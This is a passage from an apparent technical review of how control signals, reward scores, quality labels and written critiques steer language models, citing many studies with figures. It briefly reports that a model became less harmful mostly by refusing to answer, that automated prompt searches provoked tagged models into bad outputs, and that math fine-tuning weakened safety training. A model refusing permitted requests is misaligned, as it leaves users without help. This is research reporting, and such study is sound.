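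Later models do better, though how much better depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the original prompts, but it satisfied a prompt and all nine of its variants, most of which changed the request or added to it, only 78.4% of the time. It satisfied a prompt and all three rewordings that kept its meaning 90.4% of the time.

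Even that figure overstates the effect of wording, because succeeding four times is harder than succeeding once. A model that was right 95.9% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all four right only about 85% of the time. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which combines an instruction-tuned model with a reasoning model, measures average accuracy instead. On 600 rewordings of IFEval instructions, the combined model's accuracy was 1.01 times its accuracy on the originals.

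Rewording prompts can change many individual results even when average accuracy barely moves. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, including GPT-4.1. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. The study reworded the questions, not instructions about how to answer them, so it bears only indirectly on control signals.

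Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, found much larger effects on a single requirement. They asked for answers of an exact length, between 5 and 12 words, and varied only the wording of this requirement. They tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The table gives the averages for nine models.

| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
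| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

Human readers broadly agreed that such instructions mean the same thing. The third wording is as affirmative as the first, so negation can't be the whole explanation. The wording also affected how the models ranked, with Claude Opus 4.8 first of eleven on the plainest instruction and fifth on "Use no word count except N". The task was near the limit of these models' abilities, since even the best wording in the table failed almost half the time. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning switched off, so it could not draft an answer and count the words first. Wording would probably matter less for an easier requirement.

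Developers can train on several wordings of each instruction, which helped GPT-2 with new commands in the experiments on topic and length. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, finds that this raises accuracy but doesn't reliably make a model consistent on individual examples. The particular pairing of wording and example accounted for 54% of the variation on individual examples, so no single wording was best for every example. During training, at least two wordings produced opposite changes for 57% of the model's parameters, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the update. Methods that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variation in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

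### Does an instruction generalise because it is language?

Any distinctive prefix, even an irrelevant remark about bonito flakes, would be enough to identify a task that was in the training data. But FLAN had to use what it already knew about the words to perform unseen tasks, because the instructions were new and the prompts contained no examples. Flan-T5-11B had to do the same when students wrote the instructions, and it lost only 2.2 points.

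FLAN's tags achieved half the gain with a few words each, so full sentences may not be necessary. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) reports that information about the permitted answers was critical to performance, while descriptions of the input and additional constraints were not important. Replacing full definitions with short structured entries improved results. This suggests that much of an instruction's value lies in a few informative words, which a well-designed tag could also contain.

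The kind of training also matters. Alpaca, trained on 52,000 varied instructions, relied on task definitions more than the models that Kung and Peng trained themselves. When they removed the definitions of tasks without a fixed list of answers, Alpaca's score fell from 44.4 to 34.8, even with a worked example in the prompt. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, because Alpaca had not trained on prompts without instructions.

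A model can also use the words in an instruction without understanding how they fit together. When Wei and colleagues asked FLAN to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead of answering it.

The word-count experiment shows a similar pattern in much newer models. Four of the wordings Zhan and colleagues tried contain the phrase "exactly N words", including the awkward "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words". The awkward one matched the plain instruction's score, and none of the other three scored more than 6.7 points below it. The eight wordings without that phrase scored 8.6 to 30.5 points below the plain instruction. The models may be responding partly to a familiar phrase, not just to the meaning of the whole sentence. These twelve wordings can't establish this, because they also differ in length, word order and negation.

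## Numeric quality scores as training conditions

The signals in the experiments so far selected a topic, a length or a task. A developer can also label responses of varying quality with scores, train a model on them and then ask it for a high-scoring response. Quality differs from topic because users nearly always want the top of the scale, where training data are often scarcest. This labelling can begin in pretraining, but the methods below add scores during fine-tuning or later.

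### From desired returns to reward tokens

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this into conditional training on recordings of past behaviour, such as Atari games, in *Decision Transformer*. For each step of a recording, they summed the remaining rewards. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from this sum and the recent history. To use the model, an operator enters a desired total and subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 90 points and the first action earns 10, the target for the next action is 80.

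*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the method averaged 74.7 on a set of simulated movement tasks. Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action, scored 54.2, and plain imitation of the recordings scored 47.7.

By Bayes' rule, the model imitates the recorded behaviour but favours actions that tended to precede the requested return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to several returns at once.

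Decision Transformer takes in the target return as a number through a linear embedding, so a target of 4.5 enters the network halfway between 4 and 5. *Quark* (2022) brought reward conditioning to language models, but with new tokens in place of numbers. It sorts sampled outputs by reward into equal bands, gives each band its own token and puts that token before the prompt. After training, the developer samples new outputs under the top token, adds them to the pool and repeats the sorting and training.

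With five equal-sized bands, the top token always labels a fifth of the examples, so the developer never requests a category with no examples. But there is no token for an output better than the top band. The model can improve on its original data only because each round may raise the standard for that band.

### SteerLM and the HelpSteer ratings

SteerLM, a method from 2023, writes several scores into the prompt as text, such as "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,verbosity:1". *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of ratings collected for this method at NVIDIA. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses on a scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity means the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity means the amount of detail.

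The team then trained a model in four steps:

1. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of a response. It learned the five HelpSteer attributes and four others, including humour and toxicity, from an older dataset called Open Assistant.
2. They used this predictor to label the Open Assistant conversations.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to produce each response given its prompt and its scores.
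4. At test time, they requested a 4 on every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0.

The original method also samples new responses from the finished model, scores them and trains again. Wang and colleagues left out this step because it added little.

On MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the model scored 7.54, compared with 6.29 for the same base model trained on the same conversations without quality scores. Quality scores let a model learn from weak responses without imitating them when a user asks for a good one. They also carried information from the HelpSteer annotators that the other model never received. The higher-scoring model's answers were also about twice as long, which may have helped because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

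Changing one score at a time controlled some attributes better than others. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising complexity only moved the reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1. The attributes also overlapped. Leaving verbosity out of training raised the team's measure of incoherence from 2.88 to 3.72, while leaving out coherence itself raised it only to 2.97.

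This training doesn't check whether a new response matches the scores in its prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a revised method, SteerLM 2.0, that samples several responses to each prompt. A reward model, which is a network that scores responses, then estimates how likely each response is to have the scores in the prompt. Further training moves the language model towards the distribution of responses that Bayes' rule gives for those scores.

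### Rewards-in-Context and conflicting goals

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar method for conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model for each goal scores every response. The method rescales each goal's scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then writes them after the prompt to one decimal place. A response with good helpfulness and average harmlessness might have the scores 1.2 and 0.0. Llama-2 7B learns to produce each response given the prompt and these scores.

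Users of this system state how much they care about each goal, as weights that add up to one, and a formula turns the weights into scores. For N goals, the request for goal i is

- the highest score in the training data, if its weight wᵢ is at least 1/N
- min + N · wᵢ · (max − min), if its weight is lower

where min and max are the lowest and highest training scores for that goal. The table compares this rule with a simple linear one for two goals whose scores run from −2 to 2.

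| Weights | Request under the linear rule | Request under Yang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 2.0 and 0.4 |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 2.0 and −2.0 | 2.0 and −2.0 |

When a user cares equally about both goals, the model is prompted for a mediocre response under the linear rule and for the best score on both goals under the other rule. The linear rule did worse in the experiments. Each of the best scores is within the range of the training data, but few training responses have the best score on both goals.

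The online stage produces more of these responses. The team picks 20,000 training prompts and requests the maximum score on every goal except one, for which it requests a random score. The model writes a response to each prompt, and the reward models measure the response's actual scores. The team then discards any response that fails to exceed a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on at least one goal. It filters the original data in the same way and trains the model on both sets.

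Even without this stage, the model offered good trade-offs between the goals, and each of two online rounds improved them. With both rounds, the method took 153 GPU hours. Using reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of five settings of the weights took 1,477 GPU hours and produced worse trade-offs. The evaluation used reward models, so it didn't measure whether people would prefer the system's answers.

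### Twenty-five combinations, some of them empty

Two attributes with five levels each have 25 combinations. If the attributes were independent and all levels equally common, 1,000 responses would give 40 examples of each combination. Real attributes are often correlated. In HelpSteer, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.85. Suppose that complexity and verbosity were correlated about as strongly in some other dataset. The 1,000 responses might then look like this:

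| | Verbosity 0 | Verbosity 1 | Verbosity 2 | Verbosity 3 | Verbosity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complexity 0** | 150 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Complexity 1** | 40 | 112 | 38 | 8 | 2 |
| **Complexity 2** | 8 | 38 | 108 | 38 | 8 |
| **Complexity 3** | 2 | 8 | 38 | 112 | 40 |
| **Complexity 4** | 0 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 150 |

Every level of each attribute has 200 examples, but the six combinations nearest the top-right and bottom-left corners have only eight in total. An expert who wants a dense, brief answer would ask for complexity 4 and verbosity 0, which has no examples.

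No training example carries this label, so training doesn't determine what the model should do with that request. Bayes' rule doesn't determine it either, because the label has probability zero both for each training response and overall, so the formula divides zero by zero.

A model that had learned two separate controls would write a dense, brief answer. Another model might have learned that both numbers mostly indicate length and average them, so it would write an answer of medium length. This second model could fit the examples nearly as well, because the two numbers usually agree. Only the network's tendencies and prior knowledge of the words can favour the first solution.

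Asking for verbosity 5 raises the same problem on a single scale. If responses at levels 0 to 4 average 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 characters, a model could continue the pattern to 600, stay at 500, or treat the 5 as a stray character. The order of the digits suggests continuing, but a model with no training on this scale would have only such associations to rely on. A score between two seen levels, such as 2.5, is usually safer because the examples on both sides limit the plausible answers.

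### What happens at rare and extreme scores

SteerLM's standard request may ask for unusually high complexity and verbosity. It sets both to 4, while the average HelpSteer response scores 1.44 on complexity and 1.53 on verbosity, which puts the request 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for complexity and 2.7 for verbosity. High scores may have been more or less common in the fine-tuning data, which were Open Assistant conversations with predicted scores. Still, the request produced the best MT Bench result in the comparison, so asking for unusually high scores doesn't necessarily harm a model's answers.

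Yang and colleagues plotted the scores they requested for a single reward against the scores the responses earned. The two rose together, and the researchers think the model might extrapolate to higher requested scores. They suggest that extrapolation may be harder with SteerLM's small set of whole numbers than with their decimals. For two rewards, the online stage improved results, which suggests that more examples near the desired combinations of scores help. However, average rewards don't show how closely the model follows a particular rare combination.

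Text simplification provides a more detailed test of numeric control. Li and Shardlow (2024), in *How do control tokens affect natural language generation tasks like text simplification*, trained a small model, BART-base, on 296,402 pairs of complex and simple sentences. They put four numbers before each complex sentence to show how the simple version compared with it in length, spelling, word difficulty and depth of grammatical structure. For example, a length ratio of 0.85 meant the simple sentence was 15% shorter. The values ran from 0.2 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05, except that the spelling value stopped at 1.

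This grid contains 334,611 combinations, more than the number of training pairs, so at least 38,209 of them had no example. The true number is probably far higher because real sentences cluster in some combinations. A system with this many settings has to generalise to combinations it has not seen in training.

Li and Shardlow measured quality with SARI, which compares the words a model adds, keeps and deletes with those added, kept and deleted in human simplifications. The table gives the results for a model trained with the length ratio alone.

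| Requested length ratio | Score for words kept | Score for words deleted | Overall SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.3 | 69.5 | 30.2 |
| 0.65 | 56.8 | 59.4 | 40.6 |
| 1.0 | 62.4 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
| 1.2 | 61.5 | 26.0 | 31.1 |

At 0.2, the model dropped many words that people kept, and at 1.0 it deleted too little. Its deletions matched people's choices better again at 1.2, even though that ratio requested a longer sentence. All four ratios had a low point at 1.0, with a partial exception for word difficulty. This is probably because a ratio of exactly 1.0 often marks a pair of identical sentences, so the model learned it partly as an instruction to copy. A number in the middle of a scale can therefore act like a separate category, which interpolation from its neighbours would miss.

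Li and Shardlow also observed that the model recognised only the first one or two digits of settings such as 0.249452, which an earlier system had used. They argue that the remaining digits lower performance, but SARI was 43.83 with long decimals and 44.00 with rounded ones, a small difference that is not statistically significant.

Their experiment most relevant to format kept the data and model fixed and changed only how the number entered the model. The results below use the same four rounded values.

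| Form of the control signal | SARI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, so that 0.6 becomes "0", "." and "6" | 44.00 |
| One new token for each name and value together | 44.02 |
| One new token for the name and another for the value | 44.04 |

The three formats performed almost identically. When the researchers chose the best values for each format separately, the scores ranged from 44.31 to 44.65, again without a significant improvement over the baseline. Digits therefore had no advantage over new tokens for values that appeared in training. The experiment did not test values left out of training, where digits should help most.

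### When asking for a high return fails

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a guarantee for return conditioning with unlimited data. The method needs three things:

- The requested return must occur in the data, with probability at least α from every starting point.
- Actions must have nearly certain results, with a chance of at most ε that a step turns out differently from usual.
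- The target must fall by the amount of each reward received.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are H steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

With 10 steps, an ε of 0.0001 and a return that occurs in 1% of recordings, the shortfall is at most 1.02 points out of 10. If the return occurs in 0.1% of recordings, the limit rises to 10.02, more than the largest possible return, so the guarantee is uninformative. If results are fully certain, the limit is zero for any return that occurs at all.

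Requesting a high return can backfire when high returns reflect luck. Suppose one action always yields 0.9, and another yields 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. If an operator requests a return of 1, the model always picks the second action, since only that action has ever yielded 1, and its returns average 0.1. In this example, requesting 0.9 instead makes the model pick the first action.

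Other cases have no such fix. Suppose the better action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the recordings, and the worse action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action's successes then make up 9% of all recordings. A model asked for success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, while always picking the better action would succeed 90% of the time.

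Language models avoid much of this problem when a reward model scores the text. Adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text, and a fixed reward model gives the same text the same score each time. Human ratings are noisier, because a generous annotator may give an average response a 4. SteerLM's predictor should reduce this noise, since its scores approximate an average rating instead of one person's judgement.

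Coverage is harder to fix. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic problem in which the recordings mostly followed the better route badly and the worse route fairly well. For a return of k points, up to half the number of steps, the data favoured the worse route by a factor of 2.5ᵏ. Only higher returns pointed to the better route, and with 20 steps these occurred in at most one recording in ten billion.

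They also tested the problem with neural networks trained on recordings of a random walk to steer a point towards a goal. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recording had a positive total reward, and models trained on returns didn't learn to achieve one. These models did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because even unsuccessful recordings then showed which direction was better. This supports using graded scores rather than pass or fail, provided that partial successes lead towards full success.

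Return conditioning also generally can't combine the good parts of different recordings. If one recording starts well and ends badly, and another does the reverse, each is labeled only with its total return. Methods that estimate the value of each step can join the good halves. A single score for a whole response has the same weakness because it doesn't show which sentences contributed to it. Sampling new responses from the model can help by adding some that combine the strengths of earlier ones, as in the online stage of Rewards-in-Context.

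### The same labels in words

A clean test of numbers against words would label the same responses once with numbers and once with words, using the same number of levels each time. The two closest experiments fall somewhat short of this.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) kept Quark's procedure but replaced its five tokens with phrases. The phrases ran from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" for toxicity and from "Horrible" to "Excellent" for summaries. Each phrase stood for one reward band, so it contained no more information about an output than a token would. The researchers trained the summary models on Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles.

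| Measure | Quark's tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on prompts like those in training (lower is better) | 0.148 | 0.082 |
| Toxicity on prompts for stories | 0.193 | 0.113 |
| Reddit summaries preferred to those of a standard reinforcement-learning model | 36% | 50% |
| News summaries preferred to those of the same model | 40% | 48% |

Words did better than numbers in all four tests. But the gain wasn't larger in new contexts, so the results don't show that words generalise better once the model has learned the scale. The news comparison also used only 100 articles.

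The training data also differed, because after the first round each model learned from outputs it had produced under its own best label. If "nontoxic" worked slightly better than a new token at first, the model using it would get cleaner examples in the next round, and the gap could grow. The prior meaning of the words may have provided this early advantage. For toxicity, the token model was an existing one from the Quark project, so other differences in training may also have contributed. The summary comparison is stronger because the researchers trained both models themselves.

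They made a similar comparison with SteerLM on a dialogue model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted responses into four categories, and the label was either a phrase such as "Harmless and very helpful" or the string "harmful:0,helpful:2". With phrases, responses in the best category rose by 49% and harmful ones fell by 50%. With the numeric strings, the model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing to answer. The numeric label also puts the word "harmful" into every request for a harmless answer, which may have confused a model of this size. Again, each model generated its own later training data.

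Castillo and colleagues compared the two formats on nearly the same data, without this feedback loop. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on about 360,000 conversations in which each reply reflected some concept, such as electrical circuits. One version of the model received the concept as a written instruction, and the other received up to four short labels for related features, each with a level from 0 to 10 in the style of SteerLM. A judge model then rated how clearly replies reflected new concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2. Replies averaged 1.61 with instructions and 1.13 with scored labels, while fluency and relevance to the question were about equal.

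However, the instruction named the exact concept, while the labels named only the closest matches from a fixed list of 844 features. The labels were also in English, so in both versions the model could draw on what the words already meant to it. The gap therefore reflects how precisely each signal described the concept, as well as any difference between numbers and sentences.

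## Quality labels and written critiques in pretraining

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context add scores during fine-tuning, after the model has learned to imitate a lot of bad text. Developers can also label quality from the start of pretraining. This should reduce the advantage of words over new tokens, because the model has not yet learned what either means. It learns the meaning of "good" from ordinary text and the meaning of a new token from the texts labeled with it, and a pretraining corpus can contain many examples of both.

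### Good and bad tags

Labelling pretraining text by human preference goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and the team put one of two new tokens before it to mark it as good or bad. Bad text was toxic in one experiment, contained personal information in another, and broke Python's style guide in a third. After training, the team started each output with the good token.

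The average toxicity score of the outputs was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the tags. Discarding documents with poor scores also worked well and produced the cleanest Python, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Starting early also helped. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 when the model received feedback only in the second half.

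The tagged models still became more likely to produce bad outputs as another language model searched for prompts that would provoke them, with scores for bad output rising through all ten rounds of the search. On personal information, though, the tagged model took ten rounds to reach the score that a model given feedback only in fine-tuning reached after one.

These tokens had no prior meaning, since the model did not read them as containing the words "good" and "bad". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that in the fine-tuning runs, both tokens started from the usual average embedding, with a little random noise. Arbitrary tokens can therefore control quality well when the training data contain enough examples. Korbak and colleagues did not test the same labels written as ordinary words.

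### A tag for harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a special token for potentially unsafe content. They inserted the token at random positions within harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. Safe text never contained the token.

The system uses the tag to filter unfinished answers during generation, rather than having the user supply it. It keeps several unfinished answers, extends each with likely next tokens, and computes the probability the model assigns to the tag as the next token after each extension. It discards the half of the extensions with the highest tag probabilities and continues with the likeliest of the rest. The tag's probability serves the same purpose as FUDGE's discriminator, except that one network predicts both the text and the tag.

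The researchers then fine-tuned their models on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. A model with ordinary pretraining complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals and moral lessons reduced this to 20.0%, and adding the tag lowered it further to about 8%. When the tag appeared only in instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the rate was about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tag has to be in pretraining, but that last model also seems to have lacked the rewritten data, so the tag's timing may explain only part of the difference.

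In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced the tags and other safety data. The tag-based search was safest when these were present from the beginning. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, the safest models usually first received them after 20% to 60% of pretraining. Starting earlier also meant training on more tagged text, so the search could have benefited from the number of examples as well as their timing.

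### Numeric scores on web pages

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an educational quality score before each web page. The score made almost no difference to the model's average on nine tasks, which was 46.6 with it and 46.7 without it. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to the test questions raised the average to 47.0.

These scores had only three levels because the dataset had already excluded pages below 3. *Beyond URLs* used two-digit scores from the same classifier, and the average rose to 47.3. It also reached 47.3 with a free description of each page's topic and format, but stayed at 46.7 when the topic and format were chosen from a fixed list of 576 combinations. The precise number and the short text thus did equally well, although the number described quality and the text described content. However, putting the same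 five new tokens before every page gave an average of 47.1, even though they carried no information about the page. Some of these small gains may therefore have little to do with the information in the labels.

Readable web addresses can serve as quality labels without anyone scoring the pages. Gao and colleagues trained a model on pages marked with their domain names, then put different addresses before commonsense questions. The model answered 60.9% of them correctly with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content.

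### Introspective Training

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared short quality labels with written critiques. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, had a language model judge each document on its writing style, expertise, educational value, facts and efficiency. The model then gave an overall score from 1 to 5 and explained it in one or two sentences.

One version of their method converts the overall score into a label ("low", "medium-low", "medium", "medium-high" or "high") and puts it before the document. Unlike Quark's new tokens, these labels are ordinary text. The other version puts the explanation there instead. For example, the judge gave a 3 to a school geometry page about the converse of a statement. The first version would put the word "medium" before this page, while the second would put a comment that the page teaches the basics efficiently but lacks advanced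 expertise and obscure facts.

The main comparison started from a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on 95 billion tokens without feedback. The model then trained on about 106 billion tokens of Dolmino, a mixture of mathematics, code, science and web text. Only one mathematics source and one code source, about 22% of the training text, had labels or critiques. At test time, the researchers put a label or critique before each question.

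The table also gives results for a model trained on the same text without feedback. The table's first column is for tests with the labels, and the second is for tests with the critiques. In both columns, using no prefix is also an option.

| Benchmark | No feedback, tested with labels | No feedback, tested with critiques | Trained on labels | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29.7 | 29.7 | 41.2 | 59.5 |
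| MATH (competition mathematics) | 39.6 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.5 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.9 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 50.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 24.9 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 27.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 65.9 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 77.1 |
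| **Average** | 46.8 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 55.7 |
| **Average without GSM8K** | 49.3 | 52.4 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

Critiques beat labels by 2.6 points on average, but most of this lead comes from GSM8K, where the score was 41.2 with labels and 59.5 with critiques. On the other seven benchmarks, the average was 54.7 with labels and 55.2 with critiques. One of these was MATH, where critiques scored 5.1 points lower than labels.

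GSM8K is also a poor basis for comparing the formats because Dolmino contains its training questions and the score depends heavily on which documents have labels. When Cui and colleagues labelled every document instead of only those from the two sources, GSM8K rose to 68.5 with labels alone, well above the result with critiques. MATH fell to 39.8, and the overall average barely changed, at 53.2. Labelling more documents therefore changed the GSM8K score more than switching from labels to critiques did.

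### The head start from critiques at test time

The model without feedback in training scored 2.8 points higher with critiques than with labels. It had not learned to connect either signal with the quality of a document, so critiques had a head start as prompts. Compared with this model under the same kind of prefix, training added

- 53.1 − 46.8 = 6.3 points with labels
- 55.7 − 49.6 = 6.1 points with critiques

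Training on critiques thus helped no more than training on labels. On MATH, the model trained on critiques scored 2.2 points lower than the model trained without feedback did with critiques.

Critiques may give a head start because their words already have meaning from other text. A sentence that praises technical precision resembles text that introduces good technical writing, while "high" in brackets could refer to almost anything.

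Another possible reason is that the researchers had more critiques to choose from. They tried 50 critiques and five labels, and reported the best result of each kind on the same benchmarks they used to choose them. Suppose all the prefixes were equally good, but chance made their measured averages vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 50 would then look about 2.2 points better than it was, and the best of five about 1.2 points, which alone would give critiques a lead of one point. Comparing each trained model with the untrained one under the same kind of prefix removes much of this bias, because the researchers chose the untrained model's best critique from the same 50.

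The model trained on critiques may have had a further advantage if the researchers chose its prefix separately for each benchmark. They seem to have done this for the model without feedback, and to have used no prefix on GSM8K and RACE, where its scores are the same in both columns. The label results all match those for "medium-high", so they come from a single label. Picking the best label for each benchmark would have raised the label average only to about 53.6.

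### Training on mathematics or code alone

Cui and colleagues also continued training the 7.5-billion-parameter model on a single source, either mathematics or code. The table shows one label for each subject, "medium-high" for mathematics and "medium-low" for code.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.7 | 49.6 |
| Labels | 49.1 | 49.0 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
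| Critiques | 46.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 47.5 |

Labels did better than critiques on three of the four benchmarks, even though the researchers again had more critiques to choose from. They attribute the critiques' weak result on MBPP to judging criteria meant for general text, which reward educational value more than correct and well-organised code. But the labels were based on the same criteria and did very well on MBPP. The mismatch may hurt critiques more because they put the ill-suited judgments into words, such as a complaint that a piece of code teaches too little.

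There is also much more evidence for labels at other stages of training. In a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, labels raised the average from 43.1 to 48.7. In supervised fine-tuning on three datasets, they produced gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points.

They also trained a larger model further, after it had already seen 18 trillion tokens. On HumanEval, it scored 10.3 points higher with labels than without. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 87.5 with labels and to 78.3 without them, so the labels reduced the loss in math performance but did not prevent it.

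### What the labels came to mean

The model trained on Dolmino with labels averaged 46.8 when the test questions had no label, the same as the model trained without feedback. Its whole gain therefore depended on having the right label at test time. In contrast, Gao and colleagues found that training with web addresses as labels improved the model even without them at test time.

The model did better with the label "medium-high" (an average of 53.1) than with "high" (51.7) or "low" (46.6). In the run on code alone, it scored 44.8 on HumanEval with "medium-low" and 36.0 with "high". A user who relied on the English meaning of the labels would therefore have chosen "high" and got worse results. Only about 3.5% of the documents in the code dataset had the top score, and Cui and colleagues describe them as narrow in style. The model also imported unavailable software libraries more often with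 "high".

A quality label can also elicit habits that only correlate with quality. The original version of MBPP requires each program to use a particular function name. With the label "high", the model trained on Dolmino used a wrong name in 58.3% of its programs, compared with 3.9% without a label. It tended to use longer, more descriptive names, such as one that spelled out the volume of a triangular prism, which lowered its score from 49.6 to 21.8. After the researchers put the required name in the prompt, the model scored 59.4 with "high" and 52.1 without a label. The MBPP results in the tables use this corrected version.

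Keeping lower-scoring mathematics documents in the training data, with their labels, gave better results than keeping only those with the top score. With only top-scoring documents, performance got worse during long training, probably because the model saw the same few documents too often. Korbak and colleagues similarly found that discarding bad text can reduce general ability.

The Dolmino experiment also modestly tested new contexts, since only mathematics and code had feedback. On the four general benchmarks, labels added 1.4 points over the model without feedback, and critiques added 0.3 over the same model with critiques. The final averages were 55.3 and 56.0. These differences are too small to show that either format transfers better to new contexts.

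### Untested advantages of critiques

The experiment compares short English text with long English text, so it provides little evidence about whether numbers or new tokens work worse than language. The critiques also carry more information, such as the reasons for a score and sometimes the document's subject. Cui and colleagues did not vary the length, detail or format of the critiques separately.

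Their main argument for critiques is that users can describe the output they want, while labels offer only five choices. They also expect critiques to improve as judges get better. The experiments showed that text in the style of the judge's critiques can raise benchmark accuracy, but did not test whether the output changes to match a user's description.

The test critiques were also far less specific than one would expect from this argument. The coding agent Claude assembled them from critiques in the training data, along with short phrases such as "High quality content." Many are general praise that gives the model little more information than "high" does. They also stay the same for every question in a benchmark, so they contain nothing about the particular answer.

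A better test of the argument would be to ask the model for combinations of the judge's five criteria. For example, an experiment could request an expert and accurate answer with little teaching, then measure whether the explanations become shorter while the facts stay correct. Seven of the 50 critiques already describe excellent mathematical writing in different words, so comparing the model's accuracy under each of them would show how much the wording matters.

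A fair comparison of formats would need to use the same levels in every format and try the same number of candidate prefixes for each at test time, so that no format benefits from a wider search.

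## Verbal feedback in place of scalar rewards

The critiques Cui and colleagues used in pretraining describe documents the model didn't write. Developers can also collect comments on a model's own answers and use them where reinforcement learning would use a numeric reward. The comments then work like quality scores, and a user asks for an answer that would earn praise.

### Chain of Hindsight

In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) took datasets in which people had picked the better of two answers and turned each choice into a sentence such as "A bad answer is …, a good answer is …", with the answers in the gaps. They trained the model, usually the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, to predict the answers but not the words around them. Two answers to the same question are often similar, so the model could have learned to copy the earlier one.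 To discourage this, they hid up to 5% of the preceding tokens during training. At test time, they prompted the model for a "Good" answer.

The researchers hired 75 people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. These raters preferred this model's summaries in 45.3% of comparisons with a standard reinforcement-learning model, preferred the other model's in 30.8%, and called the rest ties. The model beat ordinary conditional training, which puts a feedback token before a single answer, by 42.3% to 29.6%. The two methods also differ in the number of answers in each training example, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of tokens.

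An ablation comes closer to testing the effect of the feedback's format. It compared a model trained only with binary feedback, such as "Good" and "Bad", with one also trained with fuller sentences, such as "you are a respectful and unbiased assistant". Evaluators had no preference in 74.3% of comparisons, preferred the model trained with fuller sentences in 15.1%, and preferred the binary-only model in 10.6%. The paper's text gives the last two figures as 14.1% and 11.6%.

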